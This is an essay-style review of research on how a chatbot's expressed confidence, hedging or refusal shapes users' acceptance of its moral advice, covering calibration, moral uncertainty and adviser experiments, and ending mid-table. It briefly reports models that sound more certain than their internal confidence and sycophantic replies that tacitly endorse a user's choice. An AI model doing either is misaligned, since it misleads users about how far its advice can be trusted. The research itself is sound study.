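# How AI-Expressed Confidence and Hedging Shape User Uptake of Moral Claims

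## Confidence, hedging and uptake in moral answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer moral questions as readily as factual ones. They may state a verdict flatly, hedge it, survey several positions or refuse to take a side, and which they do may affect how far users adopt the view offered. Linguists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied parts of this, but mostly with human advisers or on matters of fact, so anyone interested in moral advice from AI has to infer a good deal from that research. If users give chatbots more moral authority than the advice merits, chatbots that express doubt where it is due might reduce that excess authority.

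### One question, six answers

Suppose a student finds out that a close friend copied much of her final essay, and asks a chatbot whether to report her. The chatbot could reply in any of these ways.

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Boosted verdict | You should clearly report her. Keeping quiet is, without a doubt, unfair to the students who did their own work. |
| Plain verdict | You should report her. Keeping quiet is unfair to the students who did their own work. |
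| First-person hedge | I'm not sure, but I think you should report her. Keeping quiet might be unfair to the students who did their own work. |
| Stated probability | I'd say there is a 70% chance that reporting her is right. Keeping quiet is unfair to the students who did their own work. |
| Balanced survey | Reporting her would be fair to the students who did their own work. Keeping quiet would honour the friendship and spare her a harsh punishment. Thoughtful people come down on both sides. |
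| Refusal | I can't give an opinion on whether you should report her. |

The top four answers give the same verdict and the same reason but differ in expressed confidence, which is how sure an answer sounds, regardless of the model's internal probabilities. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "might" or "I'm not sure, but". A booster, such as "clearly" or "without a doubt", strengthens that commitment. Both terms come from linguistics, where Akbas and Hardman (2018), for instance, studied how postgraduate writers weaken or strengthen their claims. The survey and the refusal are non-committal answers because they contain no verdict, as would be the case for "only you can decide this".

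Experimenters construct their test answers in much the same way. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had a language model write a neutral reply to a factual claim or a contested opinion, then rewrite it with phrases such as "It is not clear" or "Undoubtedly" without changing the content. They found that the model's default replies contained no hedges, so these could serve as the middle level of confidence.

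Unhedged wording can also signal that a claim is settled. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) reports that hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same three disciplines. Textbook writers leave hedges out because they present most claims as settled fact, while researchers still have to persuade readers who might object. Hyland studied academic prose, not moral advice, but it seems plausible that an unhedged "you should report her" takes on some of the same tone as a textbook.

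Hedging words are also vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also took "possible" to mean something more likely when the stakes were higher, as with deafness compared with insomnia. Stating a probability doesn't fully solve the problem, because speakers round their numbers and listeners know it, so people probably hear 70% as "fairly likely". In the case of the copied essay, one would first have to decide what the 70% is a probability of.

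### What the doubt is about

The chatbot's uncertainty might be about the facts. Both essays may have drawn on the same lecture notes, or the university may expel students for a first offence, which would make reporting her a more serious step. The uncertainty might also be about the moral principle, such as whether fairness to strangers outweighs loyalty to a friend. Or it might be about whether questions like this one have right answers at all.

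Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable, rather than about the facts. It includes the doubt about loyalty but not the doubt about lecture notes. Doubt about whether moral questions have right answers is more general and belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true.

These doubts call for different responses from the user. She can resolve the one about the lecture notes by comparing the two essays, but to decide how much loyalty is worth, she has to think about it. If she comes to believe that there is no right answer, she may reasonably wonder why she should think any further. Yet "I'm not sure, but I think you should report her" could express any of these doubts equally well, and so could the 70%. A 70% chance that the friend copied is compatible with complete certainty that copiers should face consequences. If there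 is no right answer, it is hard to see what a 70% chance of being right could mean. This is also a problem for calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often claims stated with that confidence are right. It is less of a problem for faithful expression, the agreement between how confident an answer sounds and the model's confidence as measured internally or by repeated sampling.

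Hedges can also serve purposes other than expressing doubt. Hyland lists three functions of hedges in academic writing: they state a claim with the precision the evidence allows, protect the writer's reputation if the claim proves wrong, and show respect for readers by treating them as colleagues who will judge for themselves. All three help the writer get the claim accepted. Philosophers in Hyland's sample hedge about twice as often as physicists (18.5 hedges per thousand words against 9.6), but they are still trying to persuade. A user who reads "I think" in a moral answer has little to go on in deciding whether it expresses uncertainty or politeness.

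### Measuring uptake

Uptake is the change in a user's judgment towards the answer received. The usual experiment asks people for a judgment, shows them the advice and asks again. In research on numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. For example, a student rates "I should report her" at 30 on a scale from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree), and the chatbot's rating is 80. If she then moves to 45, she has covered 15 of the 50 points between their ratings, so the weight is 0.3. If she moves to 55, the weight is 0.5.

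In the second outcome, she has also crossed the midpoint and now leans towards reporting. Wu and colleagues measure whether people switch sides separately from how far they move. They subtract 50 from every rating, so that the sign gives the person's stance and the distance from zero gives its strength, and they block the slider at the midpoint so that everyone has to lean one way. A belief switch occurs when the initial and final ratings have opposite signs. The belief shift is the final rating minus the initial one, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the side the AI took. The student starts at −20, so ending at −5 is a shift of 15 with no switch, and ending at +5 is a shift of 25 with a switch.

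A study's choice of measure affects how much uptake it finds. Wu and colleagues ran the procedure with 304 people on factual claims and on opinions taken from an online debating forum, and 21.0% of responses switched to the AI's side. In another 28.7%, people already agreed with the AI and grew more convinced, and in 9.0% they disagreed and softened without switching. Counting only switches would have missed these last two groups, which make up more than a third of all responses and also moved towards the AI. In a further 19.3%, people moved away from the AI's position. Weight-of-advice calculations typically record such moves as zero, which makes advice look slightly more persuasive than it is. Some of these people had misread which side the AI was on, and the figure fell to 12.2% when the researchers used the stance participants thought they had seen.

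Hedged answers make the weight of advice harder to calculate, because researchers have to assign the adviser a position. Suppose the student reads "I'm not sure, but I think you should report her" and moves from 30 to 45. If the chatbot's position is coded as 80, her weight is 0.3. But she may have taken the hedge as part of the message and understood the advice as closer to 65. She would then have moved 15 of 35 points, for a weight of about 0.43. A drop in measured uptake after a hedge can mean that users trusted the advice less, or that they trusted it fully but understood it as milder. The belief shift requires only the adviser's side, not an exact position, but it cannot distinguish these two explanations either.

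The formula can't be applied to a refusal, because there is no advice to put in the denominator. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, a study of personal finance decisions, point out that theories of advice-taking have assumed that advice is always given. Researchers can still compare the final judgments of people who received a non-committal answer with those of people who received a verdict or no answer.

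People's ratings of an adviser are a poor substitute for measuring uptake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants make a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or with no advice. The decision had a moral side and real incentives. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but donations were the same in all three groups, so the higher ratings came with no measurable uptake.

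### Deference and undue authority

Uptake figures don't show why someone moved toward the advice. The student who went from 30 to 55 may never have thought about her classmates until the chatbot mentioned them, and on reflection found that they mattered to her, or she may have moved just because a chatbot told her to. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, but only the second case is deference, which means adopting a claim because of who or what said it rather than because of the reasons given. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, add that the two often mix, so a person can defer in part.

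In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), the philosopher Robert Howell imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions, yet most people still feel that something is wrong with using it. He defines deference by what sustains a belief, so a person who forms a view because of advice but then holds it for her own reasons has not deferred. He also thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. Relying on an adviser's knowledge of the non-moral facts seems harmless to him, letting an adviser weigh one's own values is somewhat troubling, and taking on a new value because the adviser holds it is the most troubling. If he is right, an AI that hedges about the facts of a case is cautioning users against the least troubling kind of deference.

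Andow (2020), in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, confirmed experimentally that people treat moral testimony differently from testimony about non-moral matters such as geography. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion of moral testimony to a sense that the adviser is no better placed to judge moral questions than the person asking. Landes and colleagues summarise other philosophers' objections that a person who defers stunts her moral growth or is untrue to herself, even when the advice is correct. By contrast, *Moral Deference* argues that people have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, which sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert.

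So deference is not always a mistake. The concern is undue authority, meaning influence on a user's judgment beyond what the adviser's reliability and reasons justify. Researchers have a workable version of this idea for questions with right answers to check against. Wolczynski and colleagues describe over-reliance as accepting inferior recommendations because one cannot recognise when the AI is wrong. Nobody has an answer key for the copied essay. Howell doubts the argument that an adviser's moral reliability is impossible to establish because anyone able to mark its past verdicts would not need its advice. A person can test an adviser on questions she is sure of and then rely on it for others. Or she can take other people's word that the adviser is reliable, as people do with scientists whose record they have never checked. The student could try either with a chatbot, although a good record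 on easy cases may be little evidence that it is reliable on the hard one she has brought.

Experimenters have no answer key for moral questions, so they look for indirect signs. Landes and colleagues examine whether advice persuades more when people think well of the adviser, and whether a recommendation persuades as much without reasons as with them.

### Where the authority might go

A hedge might reduce the AI's authority over a user's moral judgment, which would be good, at least where that authority was undue. It might instead move the authority elsewhere, and there are at least four places it could move to.

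Users could take a hedge as evidence of the adviser's character. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers persuaded people at first but lost credibility once they turned out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged held up better. People who read "I'm not sure, but" as a mark of honesty may trust the verdict less but the source more. However, the research concerns human speakers whose errors came to light. Moral errors seldom come to light so plainly, so a confident adviser may never lose credibility, and it is unclear what one who hedges gains by comparison.

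The choice and order of considerations could also carry authority. The balanced survey in the table opens with fairness to other students and leaves out both the teacher and the friend's own reasons for cheating. Selecting the considerations is already part of making the decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much users care about which considerations an adviser uses. The researchers wrote replies to eight everyday moral dilemmas in which either of two competing values could support either decision, and let 121 people choose among three AI advisers. The most popular choice, at 40%, was the adviser that reasoned from the participant's own priorities but recommended the opposite of what those priorities seemed to favour. The study measured which adviser people would ask, not whether they would change their minds, and all the replies sounded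 confident.

A third possibility is that a recommendation carries authority even when it is hedged. A student who reads "I'm not sure, but I think you should report her" may remember "report her" and forget the rest. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people read advice from ChatGPT and then judged whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice swayed them whether or not it came with an argument. If advice can sway people without an argument, it may also sway them without sounding confident, though the study did not vary how confident the advice sounded.

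Finally, users could become more confident in their first opinion because the chatbot seems to approve of it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) notes that a reply that looks neutral can implicitly endorse what the user has done. The student started at 30, already inclined to keep quiet. Suppose she reads the survey, concludes that keeping quiet is one of the respectable options and ends at 20. She has not switched, and the chatbot never told her to keep quiet, so an experiment that counts only switches, or only movement towards a verdict, would find no influence.

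## Theory: what a calibrated moral answer would report

A hedge can correct a user's trust only if it turns up more often on claims that deserve less trust. For factual claims, researchers test this by measuring calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence p, a share p of the claims it states with that confidence are right:

P(claim is right | stated confidence = p) = p

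If a model is calibrated, seven in ten of the claims it states with 70% confidence should be true. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort claims into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of claims that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its bin. Suppose a model states 100 claims at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 58 are right. The gaps are 10 and 2 points, so the error is 6 points.

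A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. If half the answers in a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a model that assigns 50% probability to "yes" every time is perfectly calibrated. Researchers often also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The 50% model would score 0.25, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

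### The missing answer key

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that standard calibration metrics need only a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each example. They see little excuse for not reporting calibration, since most benchmarks already provide both. But a moral question comes with no correctness judgment. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, notes that a model can't supply that judgment itself, because calibration requires an external source of ground truth.

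Whether a moral answer key could exist depends on metaethics. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) considers how the main metaethical theories might apply to machines, and those theories have different consequences for calibration. If objective realism is true, moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, so a key exists, but nobody has access to it. If relativism is true, each culture could have its own key, and a model could be well calibrated against one and badly calibrated against another. According to error theory, moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false, so the only calibrated confidence in "you ought to report her" is zero. And if non-cognitivists are right that moral claims express attitudes rather than beliefs, a stated confidence of 70% may not be the probability of anything.

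Testing models only on moral questions that almost everyone answers the same way, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, could give misleading results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of non-moral tasks, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. If moral questions follow the same pattern, a test on easy cases would show underconfidence even though models are overconfident on the dilemmas people bring to them.

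Without an answer key for moral questions, one could instead measure whether a model's wording matches its own probabilities, how much people disagree, whether the model's verdict stays the same when the question is reworded, or how credence divides among moral theories.

### Faithful expression

A calibrated model can still mislead people. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model whose probabilities match its accuracy perfectly, but the user never sees them and reads only text that sounds certain. Expression is faithful when the wording matches the model's probabilities, and measuring this doesn't require an answer key.

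Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured it in 16 models, most of them released in 2024. They had another model split each answer into assertions and rate from 0 to 1 how decisively the text put each one. To estimate the original model's confidence in an assertion, they generated 20 more answers to the same question and counted the share that supported it, with an answer that had no bearing on it counting as half. The faithfulness of an answer with N assertions is

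F = 1 − (1/N) · Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

The plain verdict on the copied essay asserts that the student should report her friend and that keeping quiet is unfair to others. Suppose both assertions have a decisiveness of 0.95, but only 12 of the 20 new answers recommend reporting, while 18 agree that keeping quiet is unfair. The confidences are then 0.6 and 0.9, the gaps are 0.35 and 0.05, and F is 0.8.

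To compare models, Liu and colleagues averaged F over ten levels of confidence, counting each level equally. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because its wording fits when its confidence is high and is far off when its confidence is low. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often sounded almost fully certain even when their confidence was very low. Using the best simple request to express doubt for each dataset raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62. Longer prompts with instructions to reflect on confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%. The test questions covered general knowledge, maths, science and common sense, not moral advice.

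A model can do well on this score even if its hedges carry no information, which could matter for moral answers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives 0.5 as the score when decisiveness is unrelated to confidence, but under the formula this is true only when the wording is at the extremes of decisiveness. A model that hedged every claim to the same middling degree would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than any of the averages above. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence would reveal this problem. Liu and colleagues also report these correlations, which were below 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models.

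A model can also express its confidence faithfully and still be wrong. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, extended the method to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. One of them, QwQ-32B, got 87% of a set of maths olympiad problems right but only 11% of a set of very hard expert questions. Its faithfulness scores hardly differed, at 0.67 to 0.78 on the olympiad problems and 0.66 to 0.74 on the expert questions, depending on how the researchers estimated its internal confidence.

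Three ways of estimating a model's confidence gave different results. On the expert questions, QwQ-32B's average confidence was 0.82 when estimated from the network's hidden states, 0.61 from the probabilities it assigned to each next word, and 0.70 from whether a reasoning step came out the same when the model wrote it again. So it isn't clear which number an answer should match, even when the question has a known answer. The prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed with reasoning models.

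It is also unclear what a model's internal confidence in a moral answer measures. Lu argues that current language models don't engage in moral reasoning, since they predict the next word and can't work out for themselves which principles they should follow. If he is right, agreement among 20 samples may show only how uniform the model's training was. A model whose training texts all defended slavery might produce 20 unhedged endorsements of it and get a perfect faithfulness score.

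### Disagreement and rewording

Another option is to let confidence follow opinion, so that answers sound surer where people agree. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) explain why treating the majority's answer as the right one doesn't achieve this. They studied judgments about how sentences relate in meaning, but the same problem arises with moral dilemmas. Suppose people split 60–40 on each of 100 dilemmas, and a model gives every majority verdict 60% confidence. Its confidence matches public opinion exactly, but it is scored as underconfident by 40 points because the majority verdict counts as right all 100 times. The model could only become calibrated by claiming certainty about questions that divide people almost evenly.

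Baan and colleagues instead compare the model's probabilities with human judgments on each item. They look at how often people chose each answer, how the answers rank, and the entropy, which measures how evenly opinion is split. With two possible answers, entropy ranges from 0 to 1 bit; a 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a 90–10 split 0.47. This approach is appealing for moral advice partly because "about six in ten people would report her" is a factual claim that a survey could check.

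Still, 60% agreement on a moral claim doesn't mean the claim has a 60% chance of being right. The figure changes with the people surveyed, and large majorities have held moral views that later generations found appalling. Surveying only experts helps if moral experts exist and we can identify them. People may also disagree because they imagine different facts, for example if half of them assume the university expels students for a first offence.

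A head count also doesn't measure how sure people are. Ninety people who lean slightly towards reporting the friend form a larger majority than sixty who have no doubt about it, but they aren't obviously better evidence. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) distinguishes a person's private confidence, the confidence she expresses, a computational model's uncertainty and the apparent certainty of a group. The paper also notes that philosophers' work on moral uncertainty deals with rival views held by one person, and doesn't directly explain how she should respond to other people's confidence.

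It is easier to ask the model the same question in several wordings and see how often the verdict stays the same. This differs from resampling, which repeats a single wording. Suppose the student asks whether to "report" her friend, and the model answers yes in 19 of 20 samples. When she asks whether to "inform on" her friend, it answers no just as reliably. Resampling the first wording gives a confidence of 0.95, so a faithful answer would sound almost certain, even though changing one phrase reverses the advice. Studies have found that the moral verdicts of deployed models can shift in this way.

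This measure can mislead in both directions. A model that always recommends following the rules would be perfectly stable even if the rules were bad, so a stable verdict may still be wrong. And sometimes the verdict should change, because "inform on a friend who panicked" adds a fact that may matter morally. If a verdict flips when nothing relevant has changed, that is a good reason to doubt it.

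### Credence in moral theories

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) represents moral doubt more directly, by dividing a decision-maker's credence, or degree of belief, among moral theories. If she gives a total of 60% credence to theories that favour reporting the friend, she is 60% confident that she should do so.

How divided someone looks between moral verdicts depends partly on how they count theories. In one of the book's examples, Sophie has to decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She gives 60% credence to utilitarianism, which recommends killing, and 40% to a theory that forbids it. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and gives each of them 30%. If she follows whichever theory she finds most likely, she now has to refuse to kill, although both forms of utilitarianism still recommend it. A model that based its expressed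 confidence on its leading theory would likewise start to hedge just because one theory had been split in two. Adding up the credence behind each verdict avoids the problem, since the total for killing is 60% either way.

The credences also need a source. MacAskill and colleagues mostly set aside the question of what credences people ought to have, and they say their argument does not depend on exact values. A language model's reported credence of 60% might just reflect how often its training texts favoured one side, which would make it closer to a poll of authors than to a judgment of their arguments.

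### Firm advice from a doubtful claim

How firm moral advice should be depends on what is at stake as well as on how confident the adviser is. Suppose the student wants proof before she reports anyone, and considers searching her friend's laptop while the friend is out. An adviser has 30% credence that this would be a serious wrong and 70% that it would be harmless and slightly useful.

MacAskill and colleagues use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons a theory gives for choosing an option. They defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as the default rule. For each option, one multiplies the choiceworthiness each theory assigns it by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total.

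| Option | If searching is seriously wrong (30%) | If searching is harmless (70%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the laptop | −100 | +5 | −26.5 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total for searching is 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 5 = −26.5, so the adviser should tell her to leave the laptop alone, even though the search is probably harmless by its own estimate. With these values, the advice would be the same at any credence in serious wrongdoing above about 5%. A good answer would hedge the claim that searching is wrong but state the advice firmly. A single confidence score for the whole answer would not show this difference, and a user who noticed only the firm advice might conclude that searching is clearly wrong.

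Advice can differ even more from moral belief. In another of the book's examples, Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Of her three options, two are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. MacAskill and colleagues think she should choose the third. An adviser who agreed could recommend it without hesitation while being certain that it is slightly wrong.

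The rule assumes that values can be compared across theories. The −100 comes from a view on which searching the laptop is a betrayal, and the +5 from a view on which it is harmless. If the second view's numbers should have been ten times as large, the +5 becomes +50, the total becomes −30 + 35 = +5, and the adviser should tell her to search the laptop, even though the credences haven't changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the problem with a choice between killing one person and letting five die. Utilitarians count four extra deaths and some deontologists count a violated prohibition, but it is hard to see what could make one of these worse than the other on a common scale. Philosophers have tried to find values that rival theories share, to place all theories on a universal scale, or to rescale them statistically so that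 each theory's influence is proportional to its credence. Each proposal has critics, and some theories only classify acts as permitted or forbidden, so they have no amounts to rescale.

Even when moral theories are scored on a common scale, a theory that the adviser barely believes can decide the advice. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person in the right-hand room will certainly die without help. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that they are home. The robot gives 99% credence to a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1% to a deontological theory that scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The credence-weighted totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the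 right, so the robot goes right because of the theory it gives only 1% credence. Szabo and colleagues recommend other rules, such as ranking options by their credence-weighted median score, which would send it left. An adviser's firmness can therefore depend on its decision rule as much as on its moral beliefs, and users are unlikely to know which rule it follows.

Some philosophers, including Weatherson, Harman and Hedden, whom the encyclopedia cites, reject the whole approach. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on how confident she is in them. If they are right, an adviser's doubt about principles may be informative about the adviser, but it has no bearing on what the student ought to do. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2019) argues that philosophers have drawn the practical implications of moral uncertainty too simplistically.

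### How a hedge could increase influence

The effect of an answer also depends on the listener. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* notes that users can rely on stated confidence only if they trust that it indicates accuracy. A simple model shows what follows from that. Take a user with no prior leaning, who gives a weight w between 0 and 1 to the adviser's calibration. When the adviser states a claim with confidence p, she believes it to degree

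belief = w·p + (1 − w)·0.5

This w is the weight of advice from the previous section, with the adviser's position coded as p.

A hedge can increase a chatbot's influence if it makes the user trust the chatbot enough. Suppose a user starts with a belief of 0.5 that she should report someone. The chatbot says "you should clearly report her", at 95% confidence, and the user gives its answer a weight of 0.4. The user's belief becomes 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. If the chatbot instead expresses 75% confidence, and the hedge makes it seem honest enough for a weight of 0.8, the user's belief becomes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. These weights are invented for illustration and are not evidence about real users.

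At 75% confidence, however, the hedged answer overtakes the boosted one only if users give it a weight above 0.72, nearly double the 0.4. An adviser that hedged below 68% could never match the boosted answer, even if users trusted it completely. Experiments with human advisers have tested whether expressing doubt makes people more or less credible, an effect that this calculation assumes.

The model can also be used to quantify undue authority. Suppose the chatbot deserves a weight of 0.4 however it phrases its answers. The boosted verdict then moves the user to 0.68, which is as far as it should. The hedged verdict should move her to 0.60 but moves her to 0.70, so only the hedge creates undue authority. But if the chatbot is better calibrated when it hedges, and deserves the weight of 0.8 she gives it, then 0.70 is correct. She could check the chatbot's record on factual questions to find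 out which weight it deserves, but there is no such record for moral questions, where her trust may rest on how honest the chatbot sounds.

Trust can matter even more for a user who already leans one way. The student rated reporting her friend at 30 out of 100. If we treat this rating as a degree of belief and start her at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the boosted verdict moves her to 0.56 and the hedged one to 0.66. The gap between the two grows from 2 points to 10 because a user who trusts the adviser less keeps more of her own opinion. The model leaves out the adviser's reasons, so all the influence in it is deference.

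### Responsibility and false precision

Another argument for expressing doubt is that it leaves moral responsibility with people. A student who reads "you must report her" can tell herself that she followed instructions, but one who reads "I lean towards reporting her, though I'm unsure how much loyalty should count" still has to decide how much it counts and is responsible for that decision. *Meaningful human control* (2021) argues that developers should design AI systems so that humans can bear appropriate responsibility for what happens. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that individuals and communities should keep the power to decide which goals a system pursues, so that its guidance has their consent. Neither argument is specifically about hedges, so applying them to hedging requires a further argument that telling people how uncertain an answer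 is helps keep them in charge.

That step is open to doubt. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI systems in safety-critical work, points out that a system which restricts their options weakens the causal link between their actions and the outcome, and in extreme cases makes them scapegoats when something goes wrong. A hedged answer doesn't remove any options. But if the hedged verdict moves the student from 0.3 to 0.66, when the boosted one would have moved her only to 0.56, the chatbot has influenced her decision more by hedging. She would then carry the responsibility alone, which might suit a developer worried about complaints.

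Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, set a stricter standard for professional uses of AI such as law and medicine. They ask whether a user has adequate grounds for relying on an answer, or relies on it only because of how it is presented. They don't count low confidence or generic disclaimers as humility. A system should explain what the user can do about a limitation, and keep flagging it when the user presses for confirmation. By this standard, "I don't know whether they used the same lecture notes, so compare the essays before you report her" is a better hedge for the copied essay than "I'm not sure, but", because the user can act on it.

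Expressing doubt may also make an answer seem more precise than it is. Ulmer and colleagues warn that numerical confidence can have this effect, especially when it comes from a machine, and that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread it. A chatbot that gives a 70% chance that reporting a friend is right sounds like a forecaster giving a 70% chance of rain, but unlike the forecaster, it has no record that anyone can check against what happened. Saying "probably" avoids the exact figure but still suggests that somebody has weighed the odds. MacAskill and colleagues allow for imprecise credences, so an adviser could reasonably decline to give a number. In the case of the laptop, it might say, "Searching it may well be harmless, but if it is a betrayal, it's a serious one, so I'd advise against it. I can't put a meaningful number on the odds."

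## Experiments with human advisers: when doubt weakens or strengthens advice

In the previous section's listener model, a hedge increases an adviser's influence only if listeners trust the adviser much more for admitting doubt. Psychologists have tested how people respond to doubt from human advisers, mostly on questions with checkable answers, such as who will win a baseball game. Confident advisers generally had more influence until listeners found out that the advisers had been wrong. The wording of the doubt also mattered. People thought less of an adviser who was "not sure", but they didn't mind advice that put the odds at 57%.

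### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. In the second and third, an adviser's confidence also affected how much students thought the adviser knew. This is the confidence heuristic, in which people take how sure an adviser sounds as a sign of how much the adviser knows.

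The heuristic is often sensible. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confidence and accuracy often go together, so a listener who knows nothing else about two advisers may do well to follow the surer one. The heuristic fails when an adviser has a reason to sound sure other than being right. Many professionals, for example, earn money when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is right. Van Zant (2021) adds that advisers respond to what advice seekers want to hear and to the need to simplify, so their advice can differ from what they privately believe. Chatbots can cause the same problem without a motive. A user who applied the heuristic to the models that Liu and colleagues tested would often be misled by how sure they sounded.

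Not everyone relies on the heuristic equally. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, in areas including financial advice and sports. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if this lowered their average confidence. Calibrated chatbots might benefit in the same way, since they would sound sure about some claims and doubtful about others. But someone who asks only one moral question can't tell from the answer whether the chatbot hedges everything.

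### When an error comes to light

Confidence can hurt an adviser's credibility when the adviser turns out to be wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie, describes two experiments on testimony. In one, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unsure witness more credible, according to the British Psychological Society's summary.

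Both witnesses had made a mistake, but only one had been sure about it. Tenney and her co-authors think that people were judging calibration, or how well a witness's confidence matched their accuracy, and that a confident error suggested a poor match. In later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People assume that confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about calibration, and then they judge by that instead. Judging calibration seems to take some sophistication. According to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six considered whether an informant was confident and whether she was right, but only adults discredited poorly calibrated informants.

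Listeners couldn't check what the witnesses said about the accident, but they used an error on a different question to decide whom to believe. The same could happen with moral advice, which often includes factual claims that users can check. Suppose a chatbot tells the student with the copied essay that her university never expels anyone for a first offence, so clearly she should report her friend. If she finds that the university does expel first offenders, she may also lose some trust in the chatbot's moral verdict. She might lose less if the chatbot had said "I think" about the rules.

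This kind of check has limits, even if people do apply it to moral advice. A chatbot that is right about the rules could gain unearned moral credibility, since knowing a university's penalties doesn't show good judgment about loyalty. Some moral answers, such as "Keeping quiet is unfair to the students who did their own work", also contain no factual claim that could show the adviser to be wrong.

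### When nobody can check

Sah and colleagues examined what happens when an adviser's errors are hard to discover. They showed participants photographs of people's heads and shoulders and asked them to estimate each person's weight by assigning probabilities to 14 ten-pound bands. Participants then saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $100. The researchers told participants that the adviser had seen a full-body picture and so had better information.

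The researchers had in fact invented the advisers, which let them vary confidence and accuracy independently. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unsure ones 30%. Accurate advisers named the right band for five photographs in a row, while inaccurate ones missed by two to four bands each time.

In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the person's true weight after each estimate. Confidence raised the credibility ratings of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered those of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23, as expected if people were judging calibration. But confidence had no significant effect on how far participants moved towards the advice. That depended mainly on whether the adviser had been right.

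The second experiment had 377 participants. Some got free feedback on their adviser's accuracy, some got none, and the rest could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice.

| Feedback | Confident and unsure advisers | Accurate and inaccurate advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 and 0.63 (not significant) | 0.82 and 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 and 0.60 | 0.77 and 0.79 (not significant) |
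| For sale | 0.77 and 0.54 | no significant difference |

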